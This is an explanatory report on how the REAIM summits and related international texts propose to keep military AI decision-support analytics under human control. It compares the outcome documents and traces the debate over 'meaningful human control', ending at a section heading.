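# How international summits propose to keep military AI analytics under human control

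## What are military analytics, and how can people lose control of them?

On 4 and 5 February 2026, more than 1,000 people from some 85 delegations met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The series began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. Its outcome documents propose voluntary principles for how armed forces build and use artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace* (2026), an article in the Spanish defence ministry's journal, Revista Española de Defensa, Santiago F. del Vado wrote that the delegates came to identify principles for "preventing advanced analytics in the military domain from escaping human control".

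Del Vado does not define "military analytics", a broad term for software that turns military data into assessments, forecasts, rankings or recommendations. Some of this software uses ordinary statistics. Much of the recent software relies on machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Questions of human control arise most often over AI-enabled decision-support systems, which inform or recommend military decisions that a person formally makes.

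The Dutch foreign ministry launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM), an expert body, at the first summit. The commission's *Responsible by Design* (2025) sorts military analytics by function into description (collecting, organising and presenting data), prediction (finding trends and estimating what may happen) and prescription (recommending a course of action). A single system may do one of these things or all of them.

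The same report divides military uses of AI into non-operational and operational ones. Non-operational uses include recruitment, logistics and medicine; the US Army, for example, uses software to predict wear in its equipment. Operational uses directly support missions and include intelligence, command and control, cyber operations and weapons. To decide which uses most need governing, the commissioners asked how far a use differs from civilian practice, how much harm a failure could do, how heavily the system depends on machine learning, and how easily an error could spread to other systems. Intelligence and command ranked near the top, along with weapons and cyber operations. This ranking makes sense because a bad forecast about a truck engine wastes a spare part, while a similar technique used to assess a building may affect whether the people inside it live.

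### From data to decision

In his speech at A Coruña, printed in Revista Española de Defensa, Spain's chief of defence staff, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, described the problem that such software addresses. Sensors across six domains produce an enormous amount of data, which armed forces must update in near-real time, fuse, analyse and present in a form suited to each level of command.

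In a hypothetical case, a truck is parked beside a warehouse some way behind a front line. During collection, a drone films the truck, a receiver picks up radio traffic nearby, and a phone network provides the location of a handset. Fusion then combines these records into one because they match in place and time. If the handset belongs to someone in the house next door, fusion introduces an error that later steps may never check for. Classification labels the fused record, for example as a "military supply vehicle", often with a score for how well it fits the pattern the model learned. Ranking compares the truck with other candidates by a measure the designers or staff chose, such as its value to the enemy or the chance that it will soon drive off. The software may then recommend that staff keep watching the truck or strike it at a certain hour with a certain munition.

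An officer then makes the first formal human decision, which is to approve the recommendation, refuse it or ask for more information. If she approves it, a crew carries out the attack. Someone assesses the damage, and the result goes into the database and possibly into the training data for the next version of the model. If the assessor writes "supply vehicle destroyed" because that was the label on the file, the original mistake becomes evidence for the next classification.

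In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025), Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several published doctrines into a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. They point out that staffs move back and forth between the phases and sometimes work on more than one at once. They think AI support for setting goals is still mostly an aspiration, and place most current and near-future uses in the other three phases.

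Before the officer sees anything, somebody has chosen the categories, the measure of importance and the score below which a record is hidden. Blanchard and Bruun observe that such choices can be made as early as design and development, and that a tool for prioritising targets influences which potential targets its user notices. The officer can reject an entry on the list, but she will rarely learn what the ranking left out, including the second record that would have shown the truck delivering bread.

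### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Public debate about military AI has mostly concerned autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. These weapons need not contain AI, and some writers count landmines among them. According to Blanchard and Bruun, an autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people made beforehand in general terms, such as "attack radars of this type in this area", whereas a decision-support system gives its output to a person, who makes the particular decision.

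An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only if someone believes the output and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore tend to limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, or to provide a way to switch the weapon off. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the safeguard for decision support has to be the user's ability to challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

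The line between the two categories is less firm than these definitions suggest. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot air-defence missile. In manual mode, an operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected; in "auto-fire" mode, the system engages by itself. Changing a setting therefore moves the same hardware from one category to the other. Each category also covers different uses of AI, and a rule that suits one use may be useless for another. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats the processing of intelligence separately from the nomination of targets, though both are decision support. It also has a separate discussion of "last mile targeting", in which a weapon with only limited autonomy, or one that has lost its link to the operator, relies on AI for the final approach.

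### Three ways of losing control

Approval can become a formality when nominations arrive so fast, and in such numbers, that an officer stops using her authority to reject them. GC REAIM warns that people may end up as "mere rubber stampers", and Blanchard and Bruun describe the human as a "passive approver". Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that should raise doubts, adds to the problem. Stress strengthens this bias, and long reliance on the software may erode the skill officers need to disagree with it. At A Coruña, according to Revista Española de Defensa, three senior officers of the Spanish army, navy and air force agreed that nobody should treat an AI recommendation as a binding order. That principle is sound, but it does not by itself give a tired officer the time or confidence to reject a recommendation.

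GC REAIM regards the danger as partly familiar. Armed forces have long operated weapons with little or no human oversight at the moment of use, and GC REAIM credits them with clear procedures and traceable chains of responsibility for doing so. It is unclear whether such procedures can keep up with software whose output changes with every new batch of data.

People can also lose control when a reviewer has enough time to check an output but still cannot tell whether it is right. People cannot easily inspect how a deep neural network, a model with many layers of adjustable numbers, turns an input into an output. Such models can also fail on inputs unlike those in their training data, and an adversary can corrupt that data. GC REAIM holds that people need enough knowledge of the relevant facts and likely consequences to justify an output or weigh alternatives to it.

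Understanding the software and checking its output are different tasks, though. An officer with fresh drone footage of the truck can check the label without knowing anything about neural networks, and an engineer who can explain every step of the calculation may not know whose phone it was. Blanchard and Bruun describe decision-support systems as standing between their users and the battlefield. If everything the officer and the engineer know about the truck came through the system, neither can check the label by looking at the screen again. More time would not solve this problem, but an independent source might.

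The word "escaping" fits best where software does something that nobody authorised. A program that can only draw up a list may make serious errors, but it cannot fire a weapon. Each added connection, such as access to other databases or the ability to redirect a drone or pass coordinates to a launcher, widens the range of unauthorised acts it could carry out. Blanchard and Bruun therefore ask policymakers to consider a system's links to weapons and the thresholds of authorisation around it, as well as its official category. The concern has a technical basis, since models trained on large datasets often show outputs or capabilities that their developers neither programmed nor anticipated, as GC REAIM notes. It does not depend on a machine that outwits humanity, a scenario that the commissioners discuss under the heading of artificial general intelligence and called speculative in September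 2025.

People can also lose control of a tool by using it for something it was not designed to do. For example, a unit might receive software that flags vehicles for a second look, then, under pressure, start treating the flags as a list of targets to strike. The software still works as designed, but nobody has tested whether its flags are reliable enough for choosing targets, and AI systems are prone to fail at tasks and in settings their designers did not anticipate.

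### Twelve minutes or 72 seconds

Volume alone can make human review cursory. In a hypothetical headquarters, four reviewers each have ten hours a day to check the software's list of possible targets. If the software nominates 200 a day, they can spend 12 minutes on each. If it nominates 2,000, they have 72 seconds for each, and the headquarters would need 40 reviewers to restore the 12 minutes.

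Errors add to the time pressure. If one nomination in twenty is wrong, a list of 200 contains 10 mistakes and a list of 2,000 contains 100, so reviewers of the longer list face ten times as many errors with a tenth of the time to catch each. They could sort the list first, giving each of the 2,000 items a 20-second glance, which would leave enough time to examine about 144 of them for a further 12 minutes each. The other 1,856 would pass or fail on the glance alone, so this method depends on whether reviewers can pick out the doubtful items in 20 seconds.

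The calculation assumes that reviewers never rest or tire and that items arrive evenly through the day. It ignores the analysts who prepared each file, the legal adviser, the commander, and the crew who may see the target last and call off the attack. Many nominations may also never lead to a strike. Above all, the calculation doesn't account for the evidence behind each nomination, so it can't establish a review time below which control becomes a formality. Reviewers may need only 72 seconds for a radar station that staff have watched for months, while 12 minutes may add nothing if a phone record is the only evidence connecting a man to an armed group.

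The software could also help people exercise judgement. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it is meant to handle more data than any human can take in, so that analysts are free for harder thinking. If a program has already gathered everything known about the truck, 12 minutes may leave more time for judgement than an hour of searching through files used to. That depends on whether commanders use the time they save to consider each decision more carefully or to take on more targets.

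### What the reviewer has to judge

The officer's approval carries legal weight because international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires certain judgements before an attack. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objects from civilian ones at all times, and forbids indiscriminate attacks and attacks directed at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm it may be expected to cause would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians and every feasible step to avoid, or at least minimise, incidental harm to them. All three rules apply whatever technology an armed force uses.

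Each of them depends on facts, and analytics increasingly supply those facts. Marta Bo and Taylor Kate Woodcock, international law researchers at the Asser Institute in The Hague, argue that decision-support software shapes commanders' awareness of the situation and their factual assessments, and through these the discretionary judgements that the law leaves to them (Asser Institute, 2026). For the truck, distinction depends on whether it carries shells or bread, which is what the classification step estimated. The facts may also change within minutes, as when fighters surrender or are wounded. GC REAIM warns that models may misread such behaviour, especially in crowded and fast-changing places.

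Software can estimate how many people are in the warehouse, but no sensor can measure whether their deaths would be excessive. That judgement requires weighing civilian deaths against military advantage, and the law provides no formula for doing so. Armed forces have nonetheless brought numbers into the assessment. *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey's policy note for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), takes as its example the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, a figure for expected civilian casualties that serves as a threshold in planning. Dorsey argues that the speed and scale of decision-support systems may aggravate the risks of such quantification and reinforce an illusion of precision. GC REAIM adds the psychological concern that a machine's first casualty estimate can anchor later human judgements, keeping them close to it even after new data have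 contradicted it.

Analytics can make precautions easier or harder to take. Better maps of power lines and hospitals, or a quicker estimate of who lives nearby, could help a staff choose a safer hour or a smaller munition, although GC REAIM found little empirical evidence that using AI to identify targets has reduced civilian harm. But Bo and Woodcock see a risk that AI will shorten the "friction points", the pauses in which somebody verifies a target and thinks about the context. The law requires only feasible precautions, and feasibility depends partly on time. A headquarters that works at the software's pace could come to regard a second drone pass over the warehouse as unfeasible, even though it created the time shortage itself. The Asser Institute researchers want states to clarify, among other questions, what further precautions the use of decision support requires.

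## What have the summits proposed?

Governments have long discussed autonomous weapons in a group of governmental experts under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where a single state can block a decision. The debate widened in 2023 to include AI in targeting, planning and intelligence analysis, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the SIPRI Yearbook. Four summits since then have produced five texts that bear on human control. None is legally binding, but some commit the governments that endorse them to much more than others.

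### Two texts from The Hague

The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the first REAIM summit, with South Korea as co-host, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). They had prepared its substance through regional consultations with states, exchanges with industry and an expert workshop, according to Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*. On 16 February 2023, representatives of 80 states met behind closed doors, and the Dutch foreign minister then announced a joint Call to Action. A 2023 commentary from the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore credits the endorsing states with drafting it, although the Dutch did much of the preparation.

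REAIM's Call to Action (2023) covers AI across the military domain in 25 short paragraphs. The first 16 are mostly observations. The endorsers recognise, for instance, that they may lose a military advantage if they adopt AI too late, and may cause inadvertent harm if they adopt it too early, without enough testing. They want human oversight that takes account of people's limited time and capacities, the problem faced by the officer with 72 seconds per target. They also say they will "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions. In the last nine paragraphs they invite states to write national frameworks, support further research, and call on companies to share good practice. Just Security found the result "relatively unspecific" about concrete measures and cautious in its commitments.

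The United States brought its own text to the same summit. Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* described it as a series of non-binding guidelines, and Just Security counted 12 of them. Bonnie Jenkins, then the US under secretary for arms control, said it would remain an American document for the time being and that other states could comment on it. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the following year's SIPRI chapter, dates the final version to 9 November 2023.

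That version, the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, has ten measures. States should take steps such as legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, give each system explicit and well-defined uses, test it within those uses throughout its life, and keep the ability to switch it off. They should also train the people who use AI, or approve its use, well enough to make judgements that fit the context and to reduce automation bias. The declaration's definition of AI includes software that makes predictions and recommendations, even if it works "purely in the digital realm", so the measures apply to military analytics as well as weapons. The commitment to human judgement seems to have weakened between the two versions. Just Security's summary of the first includes a guideline on keeping appropriate levels of human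 judgement over AI systems, but none of the final ten measures has that wording.

The Declaration is more demanding than the Call. Each measure begins with "States should", but a second list sets out what endorsing states "will" do, starting with implementing the measures. They will also make their commitment public and release appropriate information about how they are carrying it out. At the time of the summit, neither text mentioned the other, and Just Security found it unclear how the two were meant to fit together.

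### Seoul and Paris

South Korea hosted the second summit in September 2024. By January 2025 the process had five co-hosts: Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Manoj Harjani lists them in RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) and describes the consultations held before the Seoul summit. Workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, and an online event for Europe and North America, gave smaller and poorer states a chance to work out their positions.

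REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) has 20 paragraphs in three parts, which cover international peace and security, putting responsible AI into practice, and future governance. Paragraph 9 contains most of the principles: AI applications must be lawful, people remain responsible for their use and effects, safeguards should reduce malfunctions and bias, and "appropriate human involvement" continues through development and use. Staff should also be able to understand, explain and trace what a system produces. The endorsers listed high-impact applications that could deserve particular attention, including decision-support systems for combat operations, AI-enabled weapons, and AI in cyber, electronic and information warfare. They also stressed that work on responsible AI need not hamper research and innovation.

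Harjani considered the Blueprint a step forward from the Call but found that it contained no guidance on implementation and no commitment of resources. He suggested that each co-host lead a working group on one issue.

On 11 February 2025, at the AI Action Summit in Paris, which is not part of the REAIM series, a group of mostly European states adopted a declaration on maintaining human control in AI-enabled weapon systems. France promoted the declaration, according to its submission to the UN secretary-general, *Contribution FR rapport SGNU A/RES/79/239*. The declaration's central pledge is never to authorise life-and-death decisions by an autonomous weapon that operates completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

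How much this pledge rules out depends on the word "completely". *Amendement N° AE2* (Saintoul, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2026), an amendment in the French National Assembly, presents the declaration as a promise never to use lethal autonomous weapons, but the clause it quotes is much narrower. France had already told the UN in 2024 that "fully autonomous" lethal weapons would conflict with human control, while allowing for other lethal autonomous weapons that comply with humanitarian law. A weapon that attacks radars of a given type in an area chosen by a commander is arguably still under human control, in which case the pledge would not prohibit it.

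The pledge applies even less to military analytics, because a decision-support system formally leaves the life-and-death decision to a person. A second clause covers analytics more directly. In it, the signatories undertake that humans will remain responsible for developing, deploying and using military AI, which adds little to what Seoul's endorsers had already accepted. In HCSS's *Looking back at the AI Action Summit with Sofia Romansky*, Romansky, who coordinated the drafting of GC REAIM's report, observed that the declaration set no concrete governance measures. She thought the next step had to be putting agreed principles into practice.

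### How the Pathways to Action is built

The third REAIM summit was postponed from September 2025 to February 2026. Its outcome document, Pathways to Action, which Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as host, names no drafter and describes REAIM only as a "State-led, multistakeholder initiative". France had argued in its UN submission that armed forces should qualify AI systems against requirements proportionate to the benefits sought and the risks to avoid, and should tie each system to defined use cases for which it has passed testing. Paragraph 15 of Pathways to Action contains both ideas in nearly the same words. French officials may have contributed the passage, or the drafters may have taken it from the submission, since paragraph 3 mentions states' contributions to the secretary-general's report.

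REAIM's Pathways to Action has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first seven are a preamble about benefits and risks, related UN work, GC REAIM's report and the role of the summits. In paragraph 7, Pathways to Action declares that "the time has come to take steps towards operationalization" of the principles from The Hague and Seoul, and all the recommendations follow from that statement.

Paragraphs 8 to 12 set out the legal framework and general practices, including compliance with international law, the "responsible by design" approach, and the accountability of states and individuals for actions and omissions. Paragraph 11 covers AI assurance, the work of establishing that a system is reliable and secure. It contains a warning, new to the series, that capabilities may advance faster than assurance methods, with artificial general intelligence and "even" superintelligence as examples. The main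 rule for military analytics, in paragraph 12, is that AI-enabled decision-support systems should support human judgement and not replace it.

Paragraphs 13 to 21 cover national steps, from training and testing to legal reviews and record-keeping. Paragraphs 22 to 24 cover relations between states, including confidence-building measures and help for developing countries. The last four paragraphs are about industry, academia and civil society. Paragraph 7 addresses all these groups directly, but the text is plainly written with governments in mind. In paragraph 26 the endorsers refer to "our respective national industrial ecosystems", which is not how a university or a charity would describe its surroundings.

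### What the verbs ask for

The document's 21 recommendations are worded as invitations, although a Reuters report, published in Dawn as *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, described it as "a commitment to 20 principles". All 21 depend on the words "we invite all stakeholders", which cover the endorsing governments themselves as well as companies and universities. The Blueprint uses the same construction. The Call to Action has the fewest concrete measures of the three REAIM texts, but its wording is the most direct because its endorsers refer to their own actions, in phrases such as "we will work to ensure" and "we are committed".

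The verbs within the invitation differ in force. To affirm something is to state that one holds it to be true or right. When the states in Seoul affirmed that AI applications "must" comply with international law, they used one of the strongest words in the document for a duty they already had. States that encourage a step favour it without undertaking to carry it out. A government asked to consider a step can decide against it and still have done as asked. A party invited to do something is free to decline. "Ensure" and "conduct" are stronger because they refer to a result or an act that someone could later check for.

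Under paragraph 16 of the Pathways to Action, a defence ministry buying the software that ranked the truck by the warehouse should conduct a legal review if such software counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare. Under paragraph 14, it should consider a risk assessment, so it could comply by discussing one and deciding against it. Under paragraph 21, it should encourage the appointment of a national focal point for responsible AI, though it or another ministry would presumably make that appointment.

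Judged by their opening verbs, five of the nine national paragraphs (13 and 16 to 19) call for an act or a result, and four call on governments to consider, promote or encourage something. But the opening verb doesn't always show how specific or firm a paragraph is. Paragraph 15 begins with "promote" but describes fairly exactly what testing should include. Paragraph 23 begins with the firmer "undertake", then qualifies it with "on a voluntary basis and as appropriate".

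Soft verbs such as "encourage" allow for differences between states. The Blueprint notes that states are at different stages of adopting military AI and have different security concerns. A small force that buys all its software abroad can honestly encourage better practice even if it could not promise to ensure it. But a state with a large AI programme can endorse the same sentence without changing anything.

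### The texts compared

Four of the five texts deal with military AI in general. The numbers and letters below refer to their paragraphs and measures. TEVV stands for testing, evaluation, validation and verification of a system against stated requirements.

| Subject | Call to Action, 2023 | Political Declaration, final version, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
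| Law | Use in full accordance with international legal obligations (preamble) | Compliance with international law; steps such as legal reviews (preamble, B) | AI "must" comply with international law; encouragement for legal review procedures (7, 9, 11) | Uphold international law; conduct legal reviews (8, 16) |
| Human responsibility | Work to ensure that humans remain responsible for decisions (6) | Responsible human chain of command; oversight by senior officials (preamble, C) | Humans remain responsible; responsibility never passes to machines (9) | States and individuals answer for actions and omissions; no accountability gaps (10) |
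| Reliability | Warning against adoption without enough testing (8) | Rigorous testing within defined uses; ability to deactivate systems (H–J) | Safeguards against malfunction and bias; further talks on testing (9, 10) | AI assurance; TEVV tied to defined use cases (11, 15) |
| Explainability | Users sufficiently understand a system's characteristics and limits (13) | Methods and data that defence staff can audit; training (F, G) | Staff can understand, explain and trace outputs (9) | A challenge for assurance work; training; audit trails (11, 13, 18) |
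| Decision support | AI can shape decisions; no separate rule (6) | Within the definition of AI; no separate rule | A possible high-impact use in combat operations (4) | Should support, not replace, human judgement (12) |
| Nuclear weapons | No clause | No clause | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing decisions on use (5) | No clause |
| Implementation | Invitation to develop national frameworks (19) | Endorsing states "will" implement the measures and release appropriate information | National strategies; more dialogue (8, 10, 20) | National steps; voluntary steps between states (13–24) |

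Guidance on decision support has developed the most across the summits. The Hague summit covered it in a general remark about decision-making, Seoul included it in a list, and A Coruña gave it a separate rule. The rule doesn't specify how much time or evidence a reviewer needs, but officials can now cite it if they find software replacing their judgement.

The language on explainability, by contrast, has weakened. In Seoul, the endorsers wanted relevant personnel to be able to explain and trace a system's outputs. The 2026 text lists explainability among the technical challenges, and its firmest related request is for audit trails and documentation. It still calls for training, but the aim is to understand a system's capabilities and limitations. Records help an investigator find out afterwards why the truck was on the list, but they are much less useful to the officer who has to decide now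 if the system cannot show her its reasons.

The Pathways to Action is later than the Blueprint and has many more practical steps, which partly addresses Harjani's complaint, but it contains no working groups, budget or deadlines. The Political Declaration is the only one of the four general texts in which endorsing states undertake to release information about what they have done. The Pathways to Action includes sharing information about policies and oversight as one of several voluntary measures, and only "where consistent with national security". None of the four texts provides for anyone to check what states have done.

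### The missing nuclear clause

In paragraph 5 of the Blueprint, the Seoul endorsers singled out nuclear weapons, saying that people should stay involved in, and in control of, every action "critical to informing and executing" a state's decision to use them. Fortune (2024) opened its report on the summit with this point. The Pathways to Action does not contain the word "nuclear".

For military analytics, the important word in the Seoul clause is "informing". When early-warning software labels a radar track as an incoming missile, a leader may have only minutes to act on the label. Under the Seoul wording, people should keep control at that stage as well as at the moment of decision. Other statements are narrower. China and the United States affirmed on 16 November 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly noted their statement in resolution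 80/23 in 2025. GC REAIM likewise refers to the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The latest text, from A Coruña, therefore omits a clause that covered both the decision and the software that informs it.

The Seoul clause has not lapsed. Endorsers of the 2026 Pathways to Action say they are building on the Blueprint and undertake to make its principles better known. States that endorsed the Blueprint are still on record as supporting the clause, but a state that endorses only the Pathways to Action has made no explicit statement about nuclear decisions.

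It is harder to say why the clause disappeared. In RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu find the omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They cite as evidence resolution 80/23, on the risks of combining AI and nuclear weapons, which every nuclear-armed state opposed or declined to support.

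The votes fit this explanation, but other evidence fits it less well. In the same resolution, the General Assembly noted both the Chinese and American statement and one by France and Britain about their long-standing policy of keeping humans in control. The United States had also endorsed the Blueprint, including its nuclear clause. At least four nuclear powers have therefore accepted some form of human control when they chose the words themselves. They may object less to the principle than to other states setting its terms, or to a first step towards a binding rule. If the negotiators in A Coruña gave up the clause to win over the United States and China, they failed, since neither endorsed the document.

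### Did states take up the Global Commission's advice?

South Korea launched GC REAIM's report at a UN Security Council debate in September 2025. The commissioners proposed three guiding principles. First, military AI must comply with international law, guided by widely shared ethical principles. Second, its makers must design, develop and test it in a structured way across its whole life cycle, so that human operators keep ultimate responsibility for every critical decision. Third, institutions must support the people who develop and use it, through training and suitable design, so that they can exercise "informed human agency".

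Five core recommendations turn these principles into tasks:

1. Anchor the development and use of military AI in relevant ethical principles and international law.
2. Agree, at a legally binding level, that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control.
3. Implement national policies that guarantee human responsibility across the system's life cycle, with human-centred training and rigorous testing.
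4. Establish a permanent dialogue among states, industry and civil society on military AI.
5. Develop a centralised network of experts to spread knowledge and help states build capacity.

The second is less strict than its heading suggests. The commissioners explain that they would accept either an international agreement or national policy declarations, and a national declaration need not be legally binding.

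Harjani and Liu find all three guiding principles in the Pathways to Action, but only two of the five recommendations. They find the first recommendation in paragraphs 8 to 10 and the third in paragraphs 12, 15, 19, 20 and 21.

They are plainly right about the nuclear recommendation, but less clearly right about the permanent dialogue. The commissioners thought that a yearly REAIM meeting could be the starting point for that dialogue. The endorsers in A Coruña evidently expected more summits, since they call REAIM a platform for ideas and address requests to "upcoming REAIM hosts", but this expectation falls well short of a permanent institution. They did not set a date, a host or a secretariat, and Harjani and Liu report that the summit closed with no sign of a fourth.

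Harjani and Liu's count looks too strict on the expert network. Paragraph 24 includes regional centres of excellence, knowledge-sharing hubs, exchanges of best practice and directories of contacts, all to build capacity, including in developing countries. GC REAIM wanted its network to do much of this work. The paragraph doesn't include a single body to coordinate it, and Harjani and Liu may well be right that states are wary of paying for new multilateral platforms.

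The two recommendations that Harjani and Liu count as adopted, the first and the third, were also not adopted in full. In the first, the commissioners wanted legal principles detailed enough to identify unlawful uses of AI, including principles from the law on when a state may resort to force. Paragraphs 8 to 10 contain neither that detail nor that law. In the third, the commissioners wanted policies that "guarantee" human responsibility, but several of the matching paragraphs only encourage or promote. However, Harjani and Liu leave out paragraphs 13, 14 and 16, on training, risk assessment and legal review, which all bear on the third recommendation.

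Two out of five is therefore a defensible count if a recommendation has to appear as a distinct commitment, but it is misleading if partial adoption counts. Counting partial adoption, states took up much of the first and third recommendations, the purpose of the fifth without its central institution, a weak version of the fourth, and nothing of the second. They are very unlikely to have overlooked the second, because ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Kenya, Singapore and the United Kingdom commented on GC REAIM's work during 2025, before its report came out. Those countries include the host of the third summit and all five co-hosts Harjani had listed.

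The overlap with GC REAIM's report does not prove that the report influenced states. Legal compliance, human responsibility and training were already in the Blueprint a year before the commissioners reported, so states might have repeated them without the commissioners' advice. The clearest sign of GC REAIM's influence is paragraph 9, where the endorsers adopt the "responsible by design" approach. That phrase appears in neither of the earlier REAIM texts.

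## What counts as human control?

The REAIM texts call for human responsibility, involvement and judgement but don't define them. Deciding whether an officer who approves a strike is really in control therefore requires a standard from elsewhere. The best known is "meaningful human control", a phrase that predates the first summit by ten years.

### Where the phrase came from

In March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a British defence minister, told the House of Lords that weapons systems would "always be under human control". A 2011 doctrine note from his ministry was less restrictive. It described "only a small technical step" between a drone that reports a possible target and one that fires based on its own sensor data, and said such an attack could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

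In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation named after the treaty article on legal reviews, compared the promise with the doctrine. It pointed out that a person always sets some of a weapon's parameters, so "human control" by itself excludes almost nothing. It called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and the reason a specific object came up as a possible target. A person must start the attack with a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

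Article 36 wrote about drones, but its requirement about reasons also closely fits decision support. An officer who sees the words "military supply vehicle" beside a score is given a suggestion without the reason for it.

Article 36's memo for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), describes someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else. That person takes part in every attack without controlling any of them. In another example, control comes from limits set beforehand. A sensor-fused weapon searches an area that a commander has chosen and strikes the first object that matches a profile, such as the heat of a combat vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus might also match. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can be expected to know whether any such vehicles are there.

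Critics found "meaningful" vague. Article 36 (2016) replied that the word marks a threshold which states still have to define, and that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would leave the same work undone. It preferred "meaningful" partly because "appropriate" ties the standard to context. It then proposed what control should consist of:

- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent;
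- accurate information about the aim, the technology and the surroundings;
- human judgement and action at the right time, with a chance to intervene later;
- accountability that extends to the people who produce and maintain the system.

Article 36 drew one almost measurable rule from this list. When surroundings are equally complex, operating over a larger area or for longer makes the outcome less predictable and so reduces control.

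The term "meaningful human control" came into wide use before people agreed on what it meant. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, it is unclear whether a person should control the weapon system, its critical functions or each attack. In a policy brief for HCSS, Bode (2025) finds an implicit basis for human control in existing law on accountability, and lists "human oversight" and "human judgement" among the variations on the term.

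### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to work out what makes control meaningful. They derived two conditions for systems from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an act if it responds to reasons and she can own it as hers.

The tracking condition requires a system, meaning its people and procedures as well as its sensors and software, to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. One can test this by asking what would have happened if the facts had been different. For example, if a system that struck a truck carrying weapons would also have struck it had it been carrying bread, then nobody's reasons for sparing civilians were guiding the strike, even if a person pressed the button.

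The tracing condition requires that an outcome be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and what its use may cause. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible. An engineer who knows the classifier thoroughly but regards the strikes as the army's business does not satisfy this condition, nor does a commander who accepts the blame for software she doesn't understand.

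On this account, a system could be under human control without anyone monitoring it, and an officer's approval of every strike would not guarantee control. The account suits military analytics because people choose the categories and cut-off scores long before an officer sees a list. But it is hard to apply, because nobody can say with confidence whether a system would spare bread trucks until it has encountered many of them. Someone must also decide which reasons count when the commander wants to act quickly and the legal adviser wants another drone pass.

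Article 36 disagrees with this account more deeply. Its 2016 paper argued that humanitarian law is addressed to human beings, who must judge each attack in the circumstances at the time, whereas machines merely run processes that may resemble legal rules. If that is right, even a machine that tracked every relevant reason would leave out a judgement the law reserves for people. The Delft philosophers hold that control depends on how the whole system behaves and who can answer for it, while for Article 36 it also depends on a person judging each attack at the time.

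### Judgement or control?

The United States has long preferred a different phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise such judgment. American officials told the UN expert group in 2018 that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions within one system, and that a computer might perform some functions better than a person.

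A person can exercise judgement without having control, or the reverse. A commander may think carefully before launching a weapon that she cannot call back, while an operator with a stop switch may lack the information he needs to decide when to use it. The American phrase easily covers the commander's case because she has exercised judgement. "Meaningful human control" is harder to satisfy in her case, unless limits on the weapon's area and time of operation compensate for her inability to recall it.

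The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has tried to combine "judgement" and "control". The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), a December draft, contained the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The drafters later changed the order to "control and human judgment", which, read alone, could mean control by anything, combined with judgement by a person. According to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the earlier order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Human Rights Watch, in its statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), asked for "human" to be linked to both nouns.

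In another UN transcript, Türkiye says it understands the phrase to create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and not to require constant, direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. A UN transcript (2026) records that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November the treaty's parties gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument, so the wording may change again.

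### Paragraph 9(e) and paragraph 12

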